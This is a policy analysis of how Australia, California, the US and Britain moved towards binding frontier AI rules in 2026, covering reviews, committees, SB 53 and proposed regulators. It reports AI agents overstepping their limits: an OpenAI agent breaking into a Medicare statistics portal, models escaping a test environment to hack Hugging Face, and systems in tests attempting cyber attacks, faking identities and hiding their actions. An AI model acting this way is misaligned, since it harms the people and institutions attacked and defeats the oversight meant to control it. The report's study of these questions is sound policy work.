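The government began to move back towards binding rules three months later. In a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his department. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* contrasts this with the 2025 decision to drop a dedicated AI law.

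The government had changed direction, but not yet towards frontier safety. Albanese gave the most detail on where companies could build data centres, how much power and water they could use, and artists' control over their work. He said the government did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. A press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton listed safety among the requirements companies would have to meet, but did not explain what it would involve.

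Five days later ministers published a list of consumer safety priorities that included privacy and safety at work. On 20 August Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the committee's remit included whether existing laws were adequate, so it could carry out something like the gap analysis the Productivity Commission had wanted.

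### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. This internal model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament.

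OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The institute was responsible for monitoring the risks of frontier AI, but it depended on a company choosing to report the breach and on officials passing the report on.

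Albanese made the breach public in late September, when many Australians were already wary of AI. A JWS Research survey in August had found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### What the hearings added

On 6 October the committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had been trying to work out for itself when to report such incidents. He argued that a law could settle the question, so that "we are not making all these decisions". Anthropic's regional policy head said his company was also open to compulsory disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged reporting was at their own discretion.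 That discretion was close to the "clear gap" that the Productivity Commission had asked for.

The companies had reasons to be agreeable. Developers were waiting for permission to build large Australian data centres whose main customers would be OpenAI and Anthropic. A reporting duty would also burden the companies far less than a power to block their models. Still, their evidence made it harder to argue that compulsory reporting would deter investment.

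The committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early, as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would give the government leverage over companies that want Australian land and energy, but not over those that train their models elsewhere.

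The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers did influence the draft, their later agreement with it would be weak evidence that it had persuaded them, as with Britain's healthcare commission. The published advice still went beyond anything Albanese had promised in July.

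### The promise of a regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
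- allow independent evaluations;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute, which lacks the legal power to do so, would keep its advisory role and give the regulator technical help.

On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. The review was not independent, because government agencies ran it under the prime minister's department. Several of the recommendations were only for ministers to consider or explore a measure. The strongest concerned a possible criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The government has not published the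 full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

The government's position on binding rules had changed since April, probably mainly because of the incident. The incident gave ministers a concrete failure to fix, involving a public institution that Australians value, and they ordered the rapid review before the committee had questioned OpenAI. The July promise also helped, because the government was already preparing an AI standards law that it could add the new duties to.

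The hearings probably had more effect on what the duties contained. The government described its measures as aligned with the committee's letter, and both include independent evaluation. But ministers did not adopt everything the committee proposed. The six duties do not include early access for security agencies, and the announcement did not address copyright. Officials said the evaluators would come from the institute, whereas the committee had wanted experts stationed inside the companies.

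The new rules would also be narrower than those the Senate committee had recommended in 2024, applying to the companies that build the most advanced models rather than to every organisation that uses AI in a high-risk way. Existing law would still be the main constraint on an employer who used an ordinary AI system to reject job applicants. Ministers had therefore kept much of the Productivity Commission's approach for AI in general and made an exception for frontier developers.

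By December 2026 the government had promised this exception but had not published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which models count as frontier AI. Information Age expected legislation in 2027. The joint committee tried to fill in some of the detail in its final report, published in November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, and deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that train models abroad could satisfy the rules through the international network of AI safety institutes. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to report, but they could still investigate independently.

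The committee also asked for more money for the Australian institute. Evaluating frontier models would be a large job for a body with about A$7.5 million a year. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, had already asked who would do the work. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralson.

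## Have American reviews led to binding rules on frontier AI?

An independent review helped to shape SB 53, a California law that sets binding rules for frontier AI companies. The law took effect in January 2026, about ten months before Australia promised binding rules of its own. The best-known national review, by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also influenced legislation, but mostly on defence and investment.

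### A commission on staying ahead of China

Congress created the commission through the 2018 defence bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) noted that the commissioners would have to examine the risks of using AI in the military and the ethics of using it for national security. Their remit therefore included safety, unlike Matt Clifford's in Britain. But they could cover both topics without discussing what a private company should do before releasing a powerful model.

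Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chaired the commission, and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. When the interim report came out, Schmidt told reporters that how America adopted AI would have "profound ramifications" for its economy and its position in the world, according to HSToday. The commission organised that report around preserving American advantages.

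The commission kept this approach in its final report of March 2021. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* describes its call for more research spending to stay ahead of China and for the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also wanted digital service academies and a corps of technologists, modelled on the army's medical corps, to bring talent into the security agencies.

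The final report did discuss safeguards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the commission thought AI tools were critical for intelligence and law enforcement, but that the public would trust them only if the government respected privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. Schmidt told a congressional hearing that America had to offer a democratic alternative "in the face of digital authoritarianism", so even the case for restraint was partly about rival states. The commission unsurprisingly paid more attention to the government's AI than to chatbots, as the report appeared more than a year and a half before ChatGPT.

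### How its advice became law

The commission had unusually good access to the people who could act on its advice. Its executive director writes in the *Final Report* (2021) that members of Congress and their staff worked closely with the commission, and that government agencies lent it civilian and military personnel. Such closeness can make a review less independent, but staff on loan also know which proposals their agency could carry out and can argue for them when they return.

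Before its final report, the commission sent the president and Congress an interim batch of 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. By the time it approved the final report, lawmakers had already put several of its recommendations into a defence bill. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* says the commission then planned to work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon on the rest for six months, focusing on getting specific proposals into the next defence bill. Legislators can act much faster on a proposal already worded like a clause of a bill than on a general call for leadership in AI.

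Congress passes the defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, so a provision that would never get a vote of its own can become law as part of it. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release had passed this way. The bill enacted in December 2025 was 1,259 pages long and included a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

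However, a defence bill is better suited to instructing the Pentagon than to regulating companies. For example, the 2025 bill created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the secretary of defence. The committee must plan for adoption, assess where AI is heading and analyse its risks, then report to Congress by the end of January 2027. This could make the Pentagon take frontier risks more seriously. But AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the provision as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

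### A veto followed by a review

California's review began with SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The state legislature passed it in 2024. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

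That month Newsom asked three experts to write a report on how California should govern generative AI, including "suitable guardrails to minimize material risks". They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Asking for guardrails made it harder for Newsom to use the review to bury the subject, as politicians sometimes do after an awkward decision.

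The group called itself the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Scholars wrote its report, whereas civil servants had supported the British and French reviews. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments from experts and the public, and finished the report on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio, who was not on the French commission, was one of the draft's reviewers.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on history as well as tests of AI models in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on their products, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. The report used these cases to argue that a government should be able to check what an industry says about its own risks, an approach it called "trust but verify". It did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

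The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that governments can have evidence of a harm before it happens, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would kill many people. Safety advocates could raise a similar objection to Australia's Productivity Commission, which wanted proof of a gap in the law before any new rules. California's answer to uncertainty was to start with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reports, and to use that evidence to decide whether to do more.

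Like the French commission, the Californian group wanted policymakers to ask how much danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. But it wrote 15 months later and was more worried. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since their draft.

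The report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". This probably helped Newsom, who could praise the report without admitting he had been wrong to veto SB 1047.

### From principles to legal duties

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the working group's advice with the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

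| Subject | The working group's advice | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish more about training data, safety, security, testing before release and effects on society | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | New disclosures about training data and how people use the models |
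| Third-party assessment | Give outside evaluators access to models and legal protection | Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators and how far these took part | Compulsory audits, and protection for independent researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law, and whether to include contractors | Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Contractors, and new protection for staff outside safety roles |
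| Incident reporting | Make developers report, let users report, and start with a narrow set of harms | Developers must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days | A power for the office to widen the set of incidents |
| Thresholds | Fit the threshold to the purpose of the rule, and keep it up to date | A state department must review the definitions of covered models and developers every year | A power for the department to change them without new legislation |

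The act also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Bommasani and colleagues had argued for oversight of internal testing, because a model could behave deceptively or escape human control before anyone sold it.

The legislature credited the working group by name in the act's opening findings and copied several of its sentences almost word for word. When it repeated the working group's sentence listing three "key instruments" for increasing transparency, it kept whistleblower protections and public information sharing but left out third-party evaluations.

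### What the law left out

This omission mattered because the working group had called third-party assessment "essential". It reasoned that developers cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology alone, and that outsiders have no commercial reason to play those risks down. But the group never said the law should force companies to pay for audits. Lawmakers could therefore adopt its principles on disclosure and leave third-party assessment, which is more intrusive, to the companies.

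Wiener had wanted a stricter law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, the law that Newsom eventually signed. Initial proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" to shut down certain AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. SB 53 requires neither and gives the state no power to stop a release.

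The penalties are also small. A company that breaks the law, or its own safety framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer that only just counts as large, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law may still work through publicity, since critics can point to the specific published commitments a company has missed.

### How much did the review contribute?

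Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before the working group's draft, so the review did not create the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that the state Senate passed it on 28 May, almost three weeks before the final report. But the main duties on frontier AI seem to have been added later. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) attributes the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents to Assembly amendments dated 5 September.

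Others had been pushing in the same direction. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and SB 1047 had already tried to make companies' safety practices public. According to the act's findings, the major developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A frontier bill of some kind would probably have reached Newsom in 2025 without the working group.

It is harder to tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without the review. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, but this time he had a report from experts he had chosen, and the legislature had carefully repeated its principles. Steptoe writes that the law "reflects the work" of the group. The review probably showed Wiener what the governor would accept and gave Newsom a respectable reason to accept it. It may also have made the law weaker than Wiener would have liked, though a stronger bill would have imposed no duties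 if Newsom had vetoed it too.

### Why the two reviews had different results

Both reviews already had a bill that could carry their recommendations, the annual defence bill for the national commission and SB 53 for the Californian group. Much of the difference in their results comes from what those bills could do. The commission's allies in Congress could direct military spending and organisation every year, while Wiener had a bill about AI developers and needed an acceptable set of duties to put in it.

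Congress asked its commission how to keep an advantage over other countries, a task that naturally leads to recommendations on money, people and technology. Newsom also wanted California to benefit from AI, but he asked his group how to limit the risks. Timing helped the Californian group too, because by 2025 it could cite developers' own warnings about their models. The national commissioners had no comparable evidence about chatbots in 2021.

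Newsom's position after the veto mattered at least as much. He had rejected one set of guardrails and asked for advice on others, so he would have had trouble explaining what he did want if he then rejected a moderate bill based on that advice. The national commission reported to a president and Congress that had made no similar commitment on frontier models.

California also had more to lose, which gave Newsom a reason to keep the law narrow. The industry brought the state $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California could also regulate the companies directly, because many of the leading ones are based there.

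### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

Under the act's definitions, an AI agent can escape and attack another company without the developer having to tell California. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The same is true of unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if the deception materially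 increases a catastrophic risk.

The working group is partly responsible for this gap. It recommended starting with a narrow list of incidents to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, but it also suggested reviewing the list regularly and giving agencies enough authority to expand it. The legislature adopted the narrow list but no procedure for expanding it, since the yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

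Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. Choosing it would have helped only if SB 1047's definition of an incident had covered an attack like this one.

California has relied on other laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation for its tests. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted that officials could often use existing law against AI harms, and this case will test how well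 that works.

SB 53 may be more useful in another dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claims that OpenAI released new models without publishing promised risk assessments, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the claim is right, the state could seek a penalty, because the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

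Newsom has also returned to the idea of a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, which SB 53 left out. After the attack, he signed an executive order calling for research into one, along with two bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Washington's attempts to override state law

A federal statute can override, or "preempt", state law, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where it is preempted. Preemption was already a threat when the working group reported. Two weeks later, on 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

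President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

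However, political pressure can work without legal force. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that a state bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would also have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, so the Utah bill's failure was a setback for SB 53's influence beyond California.

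The White House's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. CBS News describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". CBS links the accord to worldwide fears of AI escaping human control and mentions no independent review behind it. Companies that break the accord face no penalty equivalent to the fines that the attorney general can impose under SB 53 on a company that ignores its safety framework.

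Congress may now limit what states can require of AI developers. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53's central requirements cover much the same areas.

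Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In both houses, the Democrats' majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

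The technology industry wants one set of rules across the country. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, argued at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, objected to a long freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under Trahan's proposal, someone would still have to decide which state laws are stronger than the federal act. That could be difficult for SB 53 if the federal act requires audits but protects whistleblowers less.

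## What turned the British government towards frontier safety in 2026?

By early December 2026, Britain still had no binding rules on frontier AI, although the governing Labour Party had promised them in its 2024 manifesto. California already had a law for frontier developers, and Australia had promised one. British ministers had nonetheless changed their approach since the early summer, when they presented AI mainly as a source of growth. On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might advance faster than people could control it, and announced a Cabinet committee and an international campaign for safeguards.

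### Growth first

Ministers had heard warnings about frontier AI well before the summer. In October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, said that Britain needed to study future risks from autonomous systems that might escape human control. Two months later an MP repeated his wording in a written question. Narayan (2025), then a minister of the most junior rank, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took loss of control seriously and that the UK AI Security Institute's role was to build evidence on it.

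Some in Labour wanted the government to act faster. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a party supporter reminded ministers of their manifesto promise and blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill.

Ministers preferred to talk about their bill on "regulating for growth", which they announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. In June a minister mentioned it in a House of Lords debate on AI and agreed with peers that regulation and growth were not a trade-off (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the government again pointed to the growth bill and praised the institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

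Burnham became prime minister that month. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister. Ministers presented the taskforce mainly as a way to support growth and improve public services. The institute's move to the centre of government may have been partly practical, because the July reorganisation also merged its parent department into a new business department, and the government had to decide where to place the institute.

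Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to have an AI minister in the Cabinet, and said he was extremely relieved that he had agreed, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He probably didn't come to office planning to make frontier safety a priority. The AI Security Institute could already get a hearing in Downing Street before the reorganisation, as the institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the prime minister's AI adviser in June.

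### Escaped agents and an untested model

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, a committee asked ministers in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The institute had also seen worrying behaviour in its own tests. In August, Eastern Eye described AI systems that had attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being told to.

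Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without British testing, which brought the subject to the Commons. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Burnham, about it, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports. Later that month the White House reportedly asked that American officials see new models first, which made the institute's access look even less secure.

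These events gave ministers reasons both for and against stricter regulation. An agent's escape from a test is a reason to regulate its developer more strictly, but a government that relies on American companies for access to their models also has a reason not to annoy those companies or the US president.

On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. The government's AI update that day listed no frontier AI bill.

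Legislators also struggled to get information. In a Business and Trade Committee (2026) letter of the same date, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In another letter that month, de Zoete told Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to ITPro, he added that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. MPs could therefore learn of a gap in testing, but neither they nor the institute could close it.

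### The human rights committee's bill

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. The call was well timed because two days earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported him.

The committee found that British law deals mostly with the people who use AI and much less with those who design it, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Regulators could not test a system before its release or block a dangerous one. Alex Sobel, the committee's Labour chair, said no country had an approach "that is fit for purpose".

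ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes the committee's proposal for a single independent body, created by law, that would write codes of practice, monitor harms and impose sanctions. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those whose systems could do more damage. The committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation and the misuse of biometric data, after a public consultation on the details.

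This bill would be much broader than the one in Labour's manifesto, which would have covered only the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Unlike the narrower bill, it could protect someone whom an ordinary AI system had wrongly refused a benefit. But it would affect thousands of organisations and take longer to write, so a minister worried mainly about AI agents escaping human control might well prefer to start with the developers.

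### October's measures

Four weeks after that report, Narayan (2026) announced the government's next steps in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He argued that Britain could not rely only on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. By then he was a more senior minister and issued the statement from the Cabinet Office.

Some of the measures were already under way. The institute had resumed testing the latest models. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments' software, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work.

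The rest were at an earlier stage. Officials were "developing" plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were "considering" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, that might require organisations to identify and report near misses involving AI. They would also "explore" whether British expertise in hardware could help outsiders verify companies' claims about how they develop and run AI.

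The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, correctly objected that none of these measures bound a developer. The pilots dealt with the government's own software and the response plans with its own officials. The cyber bill is mainly about organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and water companies, which an AI agent might attack but which are unlikely to have built the agent.

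The conditions under which Narayan had said he would consider compulsory testing arguably existed by October. But he had just recovered the institute's access through talks with the companies and the American government. According to The Indian Express, he said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models as a result. Threatening to make testing compulsory might have put that agreement at risk.

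### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November, Byrne's committee published the most detailed British proposals for regulating frontier AI. It had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the merged department. Seven of its 11 members were Labour MPs, which made its criticism harder for ministers to dismiss as opposition politics.

The committee's inquiry was still about AI, business and the future of the workforce when Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence in July. The Business and Trade Committee's transcript records that Byrne welcomed them to the "final panel". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) opens with the economic benefits of AI, but its subject is safety. In the summary, members cite agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents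 seem to have changed the committee's priorities as well as the government's.

Former employees of AI companies told MPs about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet about safety concerns. Developers assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the companies used different safety standards and each judged whether it had met its own. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table draws on its report and on the account by the Society for Computers & Law.

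| Gap | Position in November 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Companies set their own thresholds | Ministers set the limits, using the institute's technical evidence |
| Access to models | Companies give the institute access voluntarily | A legal power to require access |
| Verification of safety claims | Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access | A regulator that can require independent checks |
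| Training, testing, internal use and containment | No law specific to frontier AI | A power to pause high-risk training and testing |
| Safety evidence before release | The institute tests models if companies agree | Compulsory assessments with independent scrutiny |
| Incident reporting | Arrangements are fragmented | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
| Stopping an unsafe system | The institute has no power to do so | A power to delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
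| Releases that nobody can reverse | Some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Liability and redress | Responsibility is unclear along the supply chain | Clear responsibility and routes to compensation or other remedies |
| Whistleblowing | Contracts and money discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels for raising concerns |

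The central recommendation was an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which would create a regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable and answer to Parliament for it, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. There is a good case for this separation, because companies may talk more openly to scientists who can't fine them. But a regulator without its own experts would depend heavily on the institute, and companies might then treat the scientists as inspectors.

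Australia had promised a similar division of labour on 10 November, the day the British committee's report went through its final formalities in the Commons, so neither can have been responding to the other's announcement.

Members thought that Britain might need five approaches together, because each had limits on its own:

- **Targeted laws for known risks.** These can be precise, but lawmakers have to know about a risk before they can write a rule for it.
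- **A duty on developers to prevent harm.** This could cover dangers that nobody has listed, but companies would be less certain about what they had to do.
- **Digital rights.** People would get protections and remedies, though a remedy often comes after the damage.
- **Criminal penalties for misuse.** These may deter a person who uses a model to attack a hospital, but they would do little about an agent that attacks one without instructions.
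- **International cooperation and a convention on AI safety.** This could reach developers abroad, provided that their governments agree to it.

The committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could still regulate what companies sell in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the country, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That would work best with companies that serve British customers from their own computers, since they can change or withdraw the service. It would work much less well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee warned that Chinese developers were releasing more of these models, whose low cost would help them spread.

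A power to pause training has a similar problem, because little frontier training takes place in Britain. It could still help as part of an international system, and the committee asked ministers to pursue both. It gave them three months to publish their objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, with named ministers, milestones and an assessment of a possible treaty. The committee insisted that negotiations should not delay protection at home.

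The government had not published a formal reply by early December. By the usual two-month convention, one is due around 18 January 2027.

### The cyber attack and the institute's letter

In the last week of November, a cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to IBTimes UK, investigators had not established who was responsible.

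The following Sunday, 29 November, the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was mainly about a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next.

Inc. Russia describes their evidence in detail. It came from three years of the institute's research and from data supplied by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents that each day did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, at OpenAI's customer prices, those agents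 would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The directors argued that AI research could become dangerous before it was fully automated. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A state institute that only tests models shortly before release could discover problems too late, which is one reason Byrne's committee wanted controls on internal use.

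In their letter, the directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report.

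They said they were "highly uncertain" that AI capabilities would outpace human oversight. Progress could slow because computing power or training data runs short, or because AI systems struggle with ambiguous experimental results. Many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. Heavy use of agents also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can spend twice its wage bill on AI and still get a modest return.

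The institute had firmer evidence on cyber attacks, where it could run its own tests. It had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. But these tests measure how well AI can hack, so they don't show how soon it could design its own successor.

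### What Burnham announced on 30 November

The next day Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Parliament's specialist committees. He read them passages from the letter and said that the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

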